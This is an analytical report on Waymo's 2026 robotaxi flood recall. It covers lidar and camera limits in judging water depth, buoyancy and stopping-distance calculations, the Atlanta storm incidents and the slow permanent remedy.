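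In December 2025, four months before the flood, Waymo responded to a viral video of one of its cars in a flooded car park at Oyster Point Marina, near San Francisco. *My Car Is Driving In the Middle Of It* (Samuels, 2025) reported Waymo's claim that its cars could tell puddles from flooded roads, "stop before entering deep water" and turn round. Waymo also said that if a car entered a flood anyway, additional triggers would stop it from going further. The car in the video made a three-point turn and drove out. A good explanation of the defect has to show why the ability Waymo described failed on faster roads.

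### Detecting water

Lidar has trouble with water because it depends on surfaces that scatter light. Dry asphalt is rough, so it sends part of each laser pulse back to the sensor, while calm water behaves more like a mirror. A pulse from a roof sensor 2 metres above the road meets the surface 60 metres ahead at an angle of about 2 degrees. Smooth water then reflects about four-fifths of the light, nearly all of it away from the car. The rest enters the water, where mud scatters and absorbs it.

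Standing water often returns too little light for the lidar to measure, which leaves a hole in the lidar picture. The hole can be a clue to water, because the car's map shows a road there. But it doesn't show how deep the water is, and wet asphalt can also leave a hole.

Cameras pick up other signs of water, such as reflections, ripples, and lane markings and kerbs that disappear. These signs change with the light, the wind and the colour of the mud. A wet road at night also reflects headlights and street lamps, much as a flood does.

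Radar works better than lidar in rain, but it cannot measure the road under deep water because its waves, about 4 millimetres long in most cars, hardly penetrate water. Smooth water also reflects most of the signal away from the car. Ripples and floating debris send more of it back, and a radar could in principle use those echoes to measure how fast the surface is moving.

Heavy rain makes this harder. Glen Chou of Georgia Tech told WSB-TV (2026) that raindrops can scatter a lidar's light and momentarily confuse the car. Waymo (2026) wrote in February that its sixth-generation lidar penetrates bad weather and road spray better than before, that its cameras clean themselves, and that lidar and radar fill in when a camera's view is poor. These improvements help a car see through rain and spray, but they may do little to help it judge standing water on the road.

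According to *Edge-Based Standing-Water Detection via FSM-Guided Tiering and Multi-Model Consensus* (2026), little work exists on detecting floods in real time with a vehicle's own computer. The research closest to a robotaxi's situation is *FRED* (Malone, Demmel and Glaser, 2026), a collection of about 5,340 samples of camera, lidar and position data. The researchers drove a Renault Zoe as close as they safely could to water at five sites around Brisbane, Australia, mostly after major flooding in early 2025, and later returned to four of the sites when they were dry.

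Malone and colleagues tested five camera models on the flooded footage. They scored each model by taking the overlap between the area it marked as water and the actual water, then dividing by the combined area of the two. One model scored 87% at the Mount Cotton site, where it had been trained, but only 7% to 31% at the other four sites. A model made for urban flood videos scored between 19% and 43%, and two other models scored zero at one site.

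Two kinds of error matter most for driving. All the models had trouble detecting distant water, and the one trained at Mount Cotton missed most of a flood at moderate range, though it marked the same flood fairly well from close up. The models also reported water on dry roads, often because of shadows or uneven surfaces, which could make a car brake unnecessarily.

The models behind these scores used single images from an ordinary camera. Waymo combines several sensors and has far more driving data, so the scores don't measure how well its system performs. But the difficulty with distance comes partly from the viewing angle, which is much the same for any car.

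Floods can also make it harder for a car to locate itself. Malone and colleagues tested eight methods of recognising a place from a photograph. All eight were right every time on dry roads, but on flooded ones their accuracy fell by 5 to 18 percentage points on average. Waymo's cars have lidar and other ways to locate themselves, so flooding should affect them less.

### Judging depth and current

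A few millimetres of rain and half a metre of floodwater can look the same on the surface. Muddy water hides the road, and clear water bends light so that the bottom looks closer than it is. Chou said self-driving cars, like people, typically struggle to estimate the depth of a puddle.

Most methods of estimating depth from a picture therefore rely on an object of known height standing in the water. If a car's wheel is 70 cm tall and 40% of it is under water, the depth is about 28 cm. *Knowledge-Guided Vision-Language Inference for Image-Based Urban Flood Depth Estimation* (Liu, Mohammadi and Taylor, 2025) tested a general-purpose AI model on 654 photographs that New York residents had submitted with their own estimates of the depth. Giving the model a list of 63 landmarks, including wheel arches, door handles, knees and kerbs, reduced its average error from 15.6 cm to 8.8 cm.

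The residents' estimates were approximate, so some of that error may be theirs. The larger problem for a robotaxi is that the method needs a suitable object in view, and the first car to reach a flooded crossing on an empty road may not have one. *Knowledge-Guided Floodwater Level Reasoning for Cloud-Edge Collaborative Monitoring* (2026) adds that ordinary image models still cannot explicitly work out a water level from surrounding objects.

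*LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (Fuad and Qian, 2026) reports a much smaller error, under 1 cm on average. Fuad and Qian trained an open AI model on about 190,000 artificial street images with seven types of vehicle, four kinds of weather and water from 0 to 40 cm deep. Artificial images come with exact depths, which real photographs almost never do, but they are also tidier than real storm scenes. The model reached a promising 98.6% accuracy on real images, but this counts estimates that fall within a margin, which is a looser measure than average error in centimetres. It was designed for social media pictures, which are usually taken to show a half-submerged car. Fuad and Qian also write that self-driving cars do not perceive flooded roads robustly and that companies typically exclude such roads from the cars' scope of operation.

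*Geometric Flood Depth Estimation* (2026) uses another method to estimate water depth, combining the outline of a flood in aerial images with data on ground height. Still water is level, so the depth at any point is the height of the water's edge minus the height of the ground there. A robotaxi with a map of the road's shape could do the same calculation from street level. On a road that slopes down at 3%, for example, the water 10 metres past its edge would be about 30 cm deep.

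The calculation will be wrong if the flood has washed away part of the road, and it is less reliable in fast water, whose surface may slope. A strong current can make fairly shallow water dangerous, but neither this calculation nor the depth methods of Liu and colleagues or Fuad and Qian give the current's speed.

### How much water moves a car

The San Antonio car was probably a Jaguar I-Pace, whose published dimensions give a rough idea of how precise a depth estimate needs to be. A car floats when the water it displaces weighs as much as the car does. Jaguar says the I-Pace weighs at least 2,133 kg and is 4.682 metres long. CarExpert's *Exterior and dimensions* lists a body width of 1.895 metres and 185 mm of ground clearance.

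If the car were a watertight box, its base would cover 4.682 × 1.895 = 8.87 square metres. Each centimetre of water above the bottom of the box would lift about 89 kg, so the car would float once 24 cm of its body was under water. Adding the ground clearance gives a water depth of about 42 cm.

Published clearance figures vary. 91Wheels' *What is the kerb weight of Jaguar I-Pace?* gives only 142 mm, which would lower the result to 0.38 metres. Jaguar's *I-PACE* brochure describes an optional air suspension that can raise the clearance to 230 mm, which would increase the result to 0.47 metres. Waymo's sensors and computers add weight, but every extra 100 kg changes the result by only about a centimetre.

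Treating the car as a box is the biggest simplification. A real car has rounded ends and wheel arches, and water leaks into it, so it usually needs deeper water to float completely. Engineers at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Australia tested real cars in a tank, as Smith, Modra and colleagues (2017) describe in *Vehicle Stability Testing for Flood Flows*. According to UNSW's *If it’s flooded, forget it* (2024), a 1.05-tonne Toyota Yaris floated completely in 60 cm of water, about twice what the box calculation would give for a car of that size, and a 2.5-tonne Nissan Patrol needed 95 cm. By contrast, the car in *Full scale experimental investigations on the response of a flood* floated in 40 cm of still water, when the lift on it reached about 11 kilonewtons, the weight of 1.1 tonnes.

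An I-Pace might therefore need half a metre or more of water to float freely, but it would lose much of its grip for steering and braking before that. In the box model, 30 cm of water supports nearly half the car's weight, so the tyres carry only about half their normal load. *Distributional justice and climate risk assessment* treats roads under at least 30 cm of water as closed, because an average car starts to become buoyant at that depth.

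Moving water is worse because the force of a current rises with the square of its speed, while the lift reduces the car's grip. In the UNSW tests, water 15 cm deep and flowing at 3.6 km/h, a slow walking pace, was enough to move the Yaris. At a similar speed, 45 cm of water made the Patrol unstable. UNSW's *How floodwaters can turn cars into death traps* (2016) explains that the cars became vulnerable once water reached their floors. UNSW (2017) considers flows that hit only the wheels generally safer. On the I-Pace, water would reach the floor at about 14 to 19 cm.

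The I-Pace's battery is also in the floor. According to Fuad and Qian, water can threaten batteries under electric cars at a depth of roughly 15 to 25 cm, so water too shallow to float a car could still damage it.

A useful depth estimate would therefore have to distinguish perhaps 15 cm of water from 30 cm. Liu and colleagues reported an average error of nearly 9 cm, more than half that difference. In the box model, an error of that size changes the lift by about 780 kg, more than a third of the car's weight.

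Official advice tells drivers to stay out of floodwater rather than estimate its depth. In its *15 to float* campaign, the Australian emergency service VICSES advises people never to drive through floodwater and warns that 15 cm can be enough to start floating a small car. The US National Weather Service, whose slogan is "Turn Around Don't Drown", warns that 12 inches (30 cm) of rushing water can carry away most cars and that 2 feet (61 cm) can carry away SUVs and trucks. A robotaxi could follow the same rule, but it would still need to tell floodwater from the puddles it encounters on every wet day.

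### How early the car has to decide

Under constant braking, a car's stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. The San Antonio road had a 40 mph limit, or 17.9 metres per second. Firm but comfortable braking at 3 m/s² would stop a car from that speed in about 53 metres, and hard braking at 6 m/s² would stop it in about 27 metres. If the ADS takes half a second to detect the water and apply the brakes, the car travels another 9 metres before it starts to slow.

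| Speed | Total distance with braking at 3 m/s² | Total distance with braking at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 18 m | 11 m |
| 40 mph | 62 m | 36 m |
| 65 mph | 155 m | 85 m |

Each distance in the table includes the half-second delay and assumes a level road with enough grip. On a wet road, braking at 6 m/s² may be close to the tyres' limit. A downhill approach, which is typical of a low-water crossing, makes the distances longer.

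A car travelling at 40 mph has to recognise the water at least 36 metres away to stop before reaching it, and about 62 metres away to stop comfortably. The lidar that Malone and colleagues used reliably detects dark surfaces out to only about 45 metres. Waymo's lidar may do much better, but any lidar loses much of its signal when its beam hits smooth water at a low angle.

If a car travelling at 40 mph doesn't recognise a flood until it is 25 metres away, it will still enter the water at about 25 mph even if it brakes hard. Human drivers have the same problem and usually react more slowly. At the same speed, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 27 metres before the brakes start to work.

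Slowing down early is a sensible response to water of uncertain depth. It gives the sensors more time and a better viewing angle, and halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter. A car that has slowed to 20 mph can stop comfortably within 18 metres, so it can get close enough for a much better view of the water before it brakes. But it must then stop if it still can't determine whether the lane is passable.

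A car that reacts only once it is in the water has little time to stop. On the 3% slope, the water would be 42 cm deep about 14 metres past the edge, and a car at 20 mph would cover that distance in 1.6 seconds. The triggers Waymo described in December might stop a car from driving deeper, as they did in the marina, but a stopped car can still float away in a strong current.

### Stopping or driving on

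Stopping can also be dangerous because the traffic behind has to stop. Suppose a car is following a robotaxi at 40 mph with a gap of one second, or 18 metres, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the robotaxi brakes at 3 m/s², the driver behind can avoid a crash by braking at 3.6 m/s². If the robotaxi brakes at 6 m/s², the driver would have to brake at about 9 m/s², which is more than most tyres can manage on a wet road. Braking early and gently is therefore safer, which is another reason it matters how far away the robotaxi can detect the water.

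A needless stop can also block the road. FOX 7 Austin reported in *Waymo caught on camera stalled by puddle on Austin road* that drivers had to steer around a Waymo that had stopped for water on North Lamar. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported traffic jams behind Waymos that could not cross flooded streets. In *Busy Roadways Clogged as Waymo Becomes Stumped by Small Puddle*, Wilkins wrote that the North Lamar puddle looked small, and also described a video from the same storm in which at least two Waymos drove into a flooded road and then stopped in the water. If Wilkins read the videos correctly, the cars made opposite mistakes in one city during one storm. Making them more cautious everywhere would have kept more of them out of floods but caused more needless stops.

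Whether the car should stop depends on the probability *p* that the lane is impassable, the harm *E* from driving into impassable water, and the harm *S* from stopping for water that the car could have crossed. Driving on has an expected harm of *pE*, and stopping has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*S*, so stopping is better whenever *p* is greater than *S*/(*S* + *E*).

If entering a flood is 100 times as bad as a needless stop on a slow street, the car should stop there whenever the chance that the lane is impassable exceeds about 1%. If a needless stop is ten times as harmful on a fast road, because of the traffic behind, the threshold rises to about 9%. A car that estimated the chance at 5% would stop on the slow street but continue on the fast road, even though the water looked the same. These numbers are invented, and Waymo's planning software may not use a formula like this, but the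 example shows how a reasonable concern about rear-end crashes could produce the wrong result at a flood.

The decision is also final in the formula, whereas a real car can slow down, check the water again and revise its decision. It could warn the traffic behind with its hazard lights, pull over or turn off the road before the water. Once the car has slowed safely, the case for driving on is weak, because the risk of being hit from behind has fallen and the water may be just as deep.

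### Why people drive into floods

People often make the same mistake. According to the National Weather Service, which cites the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, more than half of flood drownings in the United States happen when someone drives into dangerous water. Floods kill roughly 100 Americans in an average year, though the number varies widely, so around 50 or more people, including passengers, probably die this way each year.

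Some people drive into floodwater because they know the road and have crossed it in the rain before. Others think the water looks shallow, especially at night, or trust a heavy vehicle to get through. They may also be close to home and facing a long detour, or have just seen another car make it across.

Some reasons people drive into floodwater, such as wanting to get home to their families, don't apply to a robotaxi. Its map can include dips in the road, and its operator can keep it away from a flooded crossing. But software could repeat some human errors. Waymo writes in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that its system draws on the behaviour of other road users when it adapts to changing conditions. That is usually sensible, but a pickup truck crossing a flood safely is poor evidence that a lower car can do the same.

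Neither San Antonio's rescue calls nor the death toll can show whether robotaxis handle floods better than people do, because nobody records most of the times a driver or robotaxi turns back.

### Possible causes of the defect

Waymo published no cause in its recall report, so every explanation in this table is an inference.

| Inference | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The ADS underestimated the depth or current | Both are hard to judge from a car | Does not explain why the defect affects only faster roads |
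| The ADS gave too much weight to the danger of stopping on a fast road | Explains the role of speed | Waymo has not described its planning rules for floods |
| The ADS recognised the water too late to stop | Stopping distance rises steeply with speed | The car had time to slow down, and Waymo does not mention an attempt to stop |
| The ADS treated the flood as a slippery road | Waymo's cars reduce speed when they detect low traction | Waymo said its cars could tell puddles from flooded roads |
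| The ADS followed the example of other traffic | Waymo's system learns from other road users | Waymo mentions no other vehicle at the scene |

More than one of these explanations could be true. For example, the ADS's estimate of the depth might have been uncertain, and the ADS might then have kept driving because the road was fast.

The second explanation, that the software gives too much weight to the danger of stopping, seems slightly more likely than the others. It explains why the problem was limited to higher-speed roads and why a car slowed without stopping. It also resembles one possible cause Waymo gave for the freeway recall, wrong priorities, though that recall involved a different defect.

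The main alternative explanation is that the car recognised the flood too late, which would also explain why speed matters. But in that case the car should have kept braking hard until it stopped, even if it ended up in the water. Waymo wrote that the car "proceeded at reduced speed", which sounds more like a decision to continue. If the car had slowed to 20 mph with more than 18 metres left, it could have stopped comfortably before the flood, but Waymo has not disclosed the distance.

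## The interim safeguards and the Atlanta storm of 20 May 2026

While Waymo developed a permanent fix, it relied on the interim limits it had set on the day of the San Antonio flood. A month later, several of its cars got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta on a single afternoon.

### How the interim remedy works

In its recall report, Waymo describes map changes that limit where the cars can drive and "weather-related operational controls" that limit when. Waymo does not list the roads, give the amount of rain that triggers a restriction, or explain who makes the decision. The route planner might, for example, avoid a low stretch of a 45 mph road whenever heavy rain is likely. In worse weather, Waymo might close a whole district or stop the service.

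Both tools work only before a car reaches the water, so they help only if Waymo knows where the flooding is. If a car comes across a flooded lane anyway, it still depends on its driving software to stop, and Waymo reported no change to how that software responds.

After the recall became public, Waymo described its safeguards in slightly broader terms. In a statement carried by the Miami Herald (2026), the company said it was "working to implement additional software safeguards", which were therefore not yet in place. It said it had already refined its operations during intense rain, "limiting access to areas where flash flooding might occur".

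TTNews reported a narrower limit, which applied to higher-speed roads where flash flooding might occur. Under that limit, a slow city street in a flood-prone area would stay open during a storm, whereas the broader version could put it off limits.

### What a weather control needs

A company needs four things to keep its cars from reaching a flood, each of which can fail: an early sign of flooding, a list of roads likely to flood, a rule for when to act, and enough time to get the cars away.

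An official alert may come too late to serve as an early sign. The National Weather Service issued its *Flash Flood Warning* (2026) for Atlanta at 5:16 p.m. on 20 May, after 1 to 1.5 inches (25 to 38 mm) of rain had fallen. Forecasters wrote that flash flooding was "ongoing or expected to begin shortly".

Alerts are also imprecise about location. The corner points in the Atlanta warning enclose roughly 50 square miles. Edwards (2026), who covers weather for WSB Radio, put the storm at about 2 miles by 4 miles, centred on the Downtown Connector, the freeway through the city. Closing the whole warned area would have kept cars off many streets that the storm missed. A control based on rain at the airport would not have triggered, because no rain fell there.

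The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reported that Waymo did not answer a question about how a car would respond to a burst water main. A rain forecast would not predict that kind of flood, so the car would have to recognise the water itself.

A list of flood-prone roads has a different weakness. Rescue records and ground heights can identify creeks and dips, but a blocked drain can flood a street that is usually safe. FOX 5 Atlanta's *This is why the Downtown Connector flooded during rush hour* (2026) explained that leaves and rubbish had collected in the city's drains during weeks of dry weather, so the storm water could not drain away. The list would therefore have to change with the condition of the drains, which a taxi company may not know.

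The rule for when to act is a compromise. If streets flood on one stormy afternoon in ten, a company that stops its cars on all of them will do so needlessly nine times out of ten, but if it waits for stronger evidence, some cars will already be in trouble. That month the choice was especially awkward in Atlanta, where forecasters described a "rinse and repeat" pattern of storms that had lasted a week and would continue (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026).

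Even a correct decision to pause service takes time to carry out. If the company stops only new bookings, a car that has just started a 20-minute trip will keep driving for about 20 minutes. FOX 5 Atlanta reported that the water on the Connector rose within two minutes.

Rerouting works only if the company knows of a dry route. Sending empty cars back to a depot may take them through the streets the company wants them to avoid. Parking them requires a dry place to stop, which one passenger's car in Atlanta failed to find.

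### The storm

Edwards wrote that the storm stayed over the city for nearly two hours and dropped more than 3 inches (76 mm) of rain. One weather station in the Old Fourth Ward, just east of downtown, recorded 4.27 inches (108 mm) between 3:50 and 5:50 p.m., according to AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026).

According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Flash flood warning hits Atlanta after downpours during rush hour* (2026), traffic cameras showed human drivers also getting stuck when they tried to drive into the floodwater on the Connector. Firefighters found four affected vehicles there, and one driver had climbed onto the roof of a car, but everyone got out safely. Waymo had restricted its freeway driving the day before because of construction zones, which may have kept its cars off that road.

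The order of events matters because Waymo blamed the speed of the storm. The table combines the weather service's bulletins with local reports, including FOX 5 Atlanta's live blog, *Atlanta flash flood warning*.

| Time on 20 May | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 3:30 p.m. | Heavy rain begins over central Atlanta, according to Edwards |
| 4:49 p.m. | FOX 5 Atlanta reports a strong, nearly stationary storm over the West End |
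| About 5:00 p.m. | Floodwater blocks the Downtown Connector |
| 5:16 p.m. | The National Weather Service issues its flash flood warning |
| 5:48 p.m. | The National Weather Service reports 2 to 3 inches of rain and rates the damage threat "considerable" |
| About 6:00 p.m. | An empty Waymo gets stuck on North Avenue, according to WSB-TV |
| 8:15 p.m. | The National Weather Service cancels the warning |

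Waymo's account conflicts with the reported time of the incident. In FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, the company said the empty car got stuck before the weather service had issued a warning, watch or advisory. WSB-TV put the incident at around 6 p.m., about 45 minutes after the service's warning.

One explanation is that 6 p.m. was when people noticed the car. TechCrunch's *Waymo pauses Atlanta service as its robotaxis keep driving into floods* reported that the car was stuck for about an hour, so if it entered the water shortly before 5:16, it could still have been there at 6. Waymo would know from the car's records exactly when it entered the water, but the company's published statements don't include that time.

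FOX 5 Atlanta's later timeline adds to the confusion by dating the "formal" warning to 5:52 p.m. The station's live blog repeated the warning at that time, but the weather service had issued it 36 minutes earlier. The later time makes Waymo's account seem more plausible.

Waymo was right that streets flooded before the official warning, since water had blocked the Connector by about 5 p.m., but this is only a partial defence. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the alerts were "just one of the inputs" in its weather monitoring. By 5:16, rain had been falling for well over an hour, and a local television station had been reporting a stationary storm for nearly half an hour. A control triggered by an inch of measured rain would have activated before the warning, though perhaps not by much.

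The company also said its other internal triggers had not taken effect when the car got stuck. It did not explain whether they activated too late or never activated. If they were late, Waymo could lower the threshold or react faster, but if they never activated, it may have needed better rainfall data.

### The car on North Avenue

The empty car got stuck near Argonne Avenue in Midtown, just north of downtown. Waymo said that day that the car had "encountered a flooded road and stopped".

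Waymo's statement is literally true, but it leaves out that the car stopped in the flood. Someone reading only the statement could picture the car waiting at the edge of the water. FOX 5 Atlanta reported that a Waymo "was seen driving into a flooded street", and AccuWeather described several videos of the car stalled on North Avenue with water up to its headlights.

The water may have been much shallower when the Waymo entered it. Ayesha Imran, whose car got stuck beside the Waymo, told WSB-TV that the water "kept rising" and that it happened very fast. She climbed out through her window, and a stranger in a truck helped her to safety.

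The Waymo could therefore have driven into fairly shallow water, stopped, and stayed there as the flood rose. That would fit Waymo's December 2025 description of triggers that stop a car from going further into a flood. It would also show the limits of such triggers, because a car stopped in rising water doesn't stay safe for long. Unlike the San Antonio car, this one did not float away, probably because the water had pooled over blocked drains instead of flowing into a creek.

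Accounts of the recovery also conflict. Waymo said on Wednesday that it had recovered the car and removed it from the scene. AccuWeather relayed a report by the local station 11Alive that someone drove the car away manually at about 9 a.m. on Thursday. Waymo may have moved the car out of the water on Wednesday and left it nearby overnight, or 11Alive may have reported on a different car.

The Watchers (2026) reported that fire officials found two unoccupied vehicles along the flooded part of North Avenue. Only one was a Waymo, and the other may have been Imran's.

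### A passenger stuck three times

Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, was riding in another Waymo in southwest Atlanta during the storm. Her usual 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. The newspaper published her account. It is more useful than the North Avenue footage for understanding how the cars behaved, because she was inside one and saw what happened before each stop.

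The car first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety in a flooded church car park. Pulling over is normally the cautious response to bad conditions, and Waymo's safety process relies on it when a car gets caught in weather it wasn't designed for. In a flood, the car also has to check that the stopping place is dry.

About 15 minutes later, near Morehouse College, the car drove into a flooded road at normal speed. It jerked and stopped for 5 to 10 minutes, then drove out by itself. Knudsen told WSB-TV that the water wasn't "incredibly deep" and that the car had not slowed as much as she expected. This doesn't closely match the behaviour described in the recall, in which the system detects a flooded lane and slows down. The car may have failed to detect the water or classified it as a harmless puddle.

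The last stop was under a bridge near Mechanicsville, a neighbourhood south of downtown. Knudsen said cars were moving more easily through the left lane, where there was less water, but the Waymo took the right lane and got stuck. The other traffic could have helped the car pick a lane, but it either didn't use that information or gave more weight to something else.

Knudsen said customer service agents had to reverse the car out of the car park and out of the water under the bridge. Waymo replied that its staff can suggest manoeuvres and provide context but do not drive the cars remotely. The agents probably suggested reversing, and the ADS carried it out. Either way, the car twice needed human help to leave water it had entered by itself.

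A notification gave an estimated wait of 54 minutes for roadside help. After Knudsen spoke to customer service, an Uber with a human driver picked her up in about 20 minutes. Waymo refunded the ride and gave her credit for future ones, but she wasn't sure she would use the service again in bad weather.

Waymo said only one car in Atlanta needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were "temporarily waylaid". Knudsen's car was presumably among the handful, since Waymo said it eventually continued without a tow. The number of recoveries is a poor measure of how well the safeguards worked, because it leaves out her car, which went into floodwater three times with a passenger on board.

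### Was this the recalled defect?

The Next Web treated the Atlanta incident as roughly the same failure as the one in San Antonio. It also attributed the San Antonio loss to the lack of a "hard-stop condition" for water, although Waymo had not published a cause. Both cars ended up in floodwater, but the recall covers only "higher speed roadways", so the speed limit matters when comparing the two incidents.

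The speed limit on North Avenue where the car got stuck was probably 25 mph. Rough Draft Atlanta's *Default speed limit lowered to 25 mph on Atlanta roads* (2020) reported that the city had adopted that limit for city roads with no other posted limit. In the City of Atlanta's *Vision Zero Action Plan* (2024), the mayor describes the change as covering all city-owned streets.

There are exceptions, however. Traffic Technology Today reported that nearly half of North Avenue is a state route. Georgia Bikes' *Vision Zero Atlanta* (2020), a city presentation, put state roads in a separate category and proposed further study before lowering the limit on some city streets where police enforced it with radar. The limit near Argonne Avenue could therefore be higher than 25 mph. Even then, it would be unclear whether the recall applied, because Waymo never defined "higher speed".

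If the speed limit on North Avenue was 25 mph, the recall probably didn't cover that road. The interim remedy might then have worked as Waymo described it to the regulator without preventing the car from driving into the flood, which would suggest that Waymo had defined the problem too narrowly. If North Avenue did count as a higher-speed road, the remedy failed to do what Waymo designed it to do.

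Waymo said the storm had developed before the restrictions could take effect. It did not argue that North Avenue was too slow for them to apply. Its explanation implies that the restrictions would have covered the street if they had triggered in time, which fits the limit on whole areas in its May statement better than the limit on faster roads in the recall report.

The speed limit alone doesn't show whether the fault was the same. Waymo has not disclosed whether the North Avenue car detected the water before entering it, or whether it slowed down. If it did both, as the San Antonio car did, the defect probably extends to slower streets. If it detected nothing, Waymo had a second problem that would not be solved by requiring the car to stop for water it had recognised.

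### The pauses in Atlanta and Texas

Waymo stopped its Atlanta service on Wednesday evening and soon paused service in other cities. On 22 May, Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026) called Atlanta the second city to lose service after severe weather, following San Antonio. The same day, TechCrunch's *Waymo expands pause to four cities as robotaxis keep driving into floods* reported pauses in four cities, while Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reported five.

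The counts probably differ because Waymo was still pausing service in more cities and its San Antonio service had been closed since April. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution later named Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston among the cities affected by that week's weather, which makes five with San Antonio.

AccuWeather and the Miami Herald also gave a count of six, but theirs referred to cities where Waymo operated, and their list left out Dallas and Houston. They reported that Waymo was recalling cars "from roads in six major cities", although the recall did not take the cars off the road.

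Pausing service across a whole city is cruder than closing particular roads, but it depends less on knowing which roads will flood. It can't help a car that is already in the water, as the Atlanta pause showed, but it can prevent further incidents during the next storm. Metro Atlanta was under a flood watch through the night of Tuesday 26 May, and Waymo resumed service there on Wednesday 27 May, a week after the flood.

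Waymo told CBS News Atlanta that passenger service had resumed in every city where it had paused. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported this but also said that San Antonio was still closed, so Waymo probably meant only the pauses that began that week. The company added that it did not make such decisions lightly, because riders rely on the service every day.

### The response from NHTSA and outside experts

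An NHTSA spokesperson told TechCrunch that the agency was aware of the Atlanta incident, was in contact with Waymo and would "take appropriate action if necessary".

NHTSA does not appear to have opened a formal investigation into how Waymo's vehicles handle flooded roads. Before the Atlanta storm, SFist (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that an investigation had preceded the recall. That is probably a mistake, because Waymo mentions none in its chronology and NHTSA mentions none in its recall letter. After the storm, Transport Topics still listed only two open investigations of Waymo, both on other matters.

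Expert reaction was fairly mild. Glen Chou of Georgia Tech, a frequent Waymo passenger, told WSB-TV that he still trusted Waymo, despite the difficulty of judging a puddle's depth, and was confident that these were small problems the company was working on. It's hard to call three stops in floodwater on one ride a small problem for the passenger, though the problems may be small compared with the number of trips Waymo completes.

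After the storm, Waymo described plans that went beyond the interim remedy. It told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it would refine its operations in extreme weather and improve the system's ability to "detect and avoid flash flood conditions". FOX 5 Atlanta also reported that Waymo's engineers were developing more software updates to help the cars handle heavily flooded roads. Waymo gave no date for the updates, and Atlanta's cars returned to service on 27 May, before the permanent remedy was finished.

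## The permanent fix, the return to San Antonio and the San Francisco storm

By the end of May 2026, San Antonio was the only city where Waymo's service was still closed because of flooding. Waymo also still had to describe the permanent fix to NHTSA. By early December, searches for documents on recall 26E026 had turned up no amended report with a final remedy, no quarterly progress report, and no Waymo post announcing that the fix was complete.

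After seven months, Waymo had probably not filed a report, or had filed one so recently that NHTSA had not yet published it. NHTSA announced the original recall within two weeks of receiving Waymo's report, and it also published the amended report on freeway construction zones.

Waymo was therefore probably still working on the final remedy, or at least did not yet consider it complete. Once it confirmed the details, it would have had five working days to report them.

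Waymo updated all its cars remotely, but changed only their maps and operating limits. Electrek (2026) wrote that an over-the-air software update handled the whole recall, so some readers may have thought the fix arrived in May.

In the freeway recall report, Waymo wrote that cars entering service "receive the latest software release", but in the same field of the flood recall report, it mentioned only the latest scope of operation.

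Waymo may have released some flood software over the summer. S&P Global's *Waymo pauses US freeway robo-taxis to update software* reported in May that Waymo was working on both construction zones and flooded roads during its freeway pause. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, but the update it described to NHTSA dealt with construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo issued two more recalls in November. Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* that they concerned closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control, so neither supplied the missing flood remedy.

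### Five months without passengers

In mid-May, Electrek and the local press expected San Antonio's service to resume that week, but it didn't. The Atlanta storm probably prolonged the closure. It cannot have caused the first delay, because Waymo had put off passenger rides until further notice a week earlier.

Karlis reported the return of customers to San Antonio on 17 September, 150 days after the flood. Waymo had served the city for only about eight weeks before the flood, so the closure lasted nearly three times as long as the service had.

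The cars drove around San Antonio without customers before the relaunch, though accounts differ on how long. According to CultureMap San Antonio (2026), they had been doing so for a few weeks by mid-September, but local television had reported driverless runs without passengers in mid-May. Waymo may have stopped these runs after the Atlanta storm and restarted them in late summer, or continued them throughout. The cars would have had more chances to encounter floodwater over a whole summer than in a few weeks, but it is unclear whether they encountered any.

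The service returned with a few dozen cars and a waiting list. On 14 October, Waymo opened the service to anyone with the app, including for airport trips, as it announced in *From the road* (2026). CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo scraps San Antonio waitlist for self-driving robotaxi rides* (2026) noted that rides were still available only in select locations.

In the same announcement, Waymo counted hundreds of thousands of riders in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa since opening there earlier in the year. San Antonio's share was probably small because service there had been closed for five of those months. The relaunched service therefore had little experience of local storms.

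### What Waymo changed

When Waymo reopened, it said it had adjusted its alerts to react quickly to changing weather such as heavy rain, according to CultureMap San Antonio. It also said it had updated the software to detect floodwater better and to adjust the car's navigation.

Faster alerts address the problem in Atlanta, where Waymo said its restrictions had not taken effect when the car got stuck. They could help Waymo close roads to its cars or send cars back to the depot sooner but, like the interim limits, they can't help a car that is already at the water.

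Better detection would help a car that recognises a flood too late or mistakes it for a puddle, but it might not have saved the San Antonio car, which did detect the water.

The adjusted navigation is the most relevant change and the most vaguely described. The car might now plan a route around a flood, turn back when it meets one, or stop, but Waymo doesn't specify which. Only turning back or stopping would correct the behaviour in the recall.

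The evidence for all three changes is Waymo's own account, which didn't include test results, failure rates from before and after the update, or the number of floods the new software had handled. An expert told Transport Topics after the Atlanta storm that Waymo would probably need more training, more simulation and a lot of driving, perhaps with people at the wheel, to collect data on flooded roads. Waymo may have done all of that over the summer without publishing it. Its decision to carry passengers again suggests that it had become more confident, but outsiders cannot check its reasons.

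### Did Waymo withdraw all its cars?

CultureMap San Antonio also reported that Waymo withdrew its whole fleet after the Atlanta storm, audited potential flood zones, and then gradually resumed service in less flood-prone markets such as Phoenix and Los Angeles.

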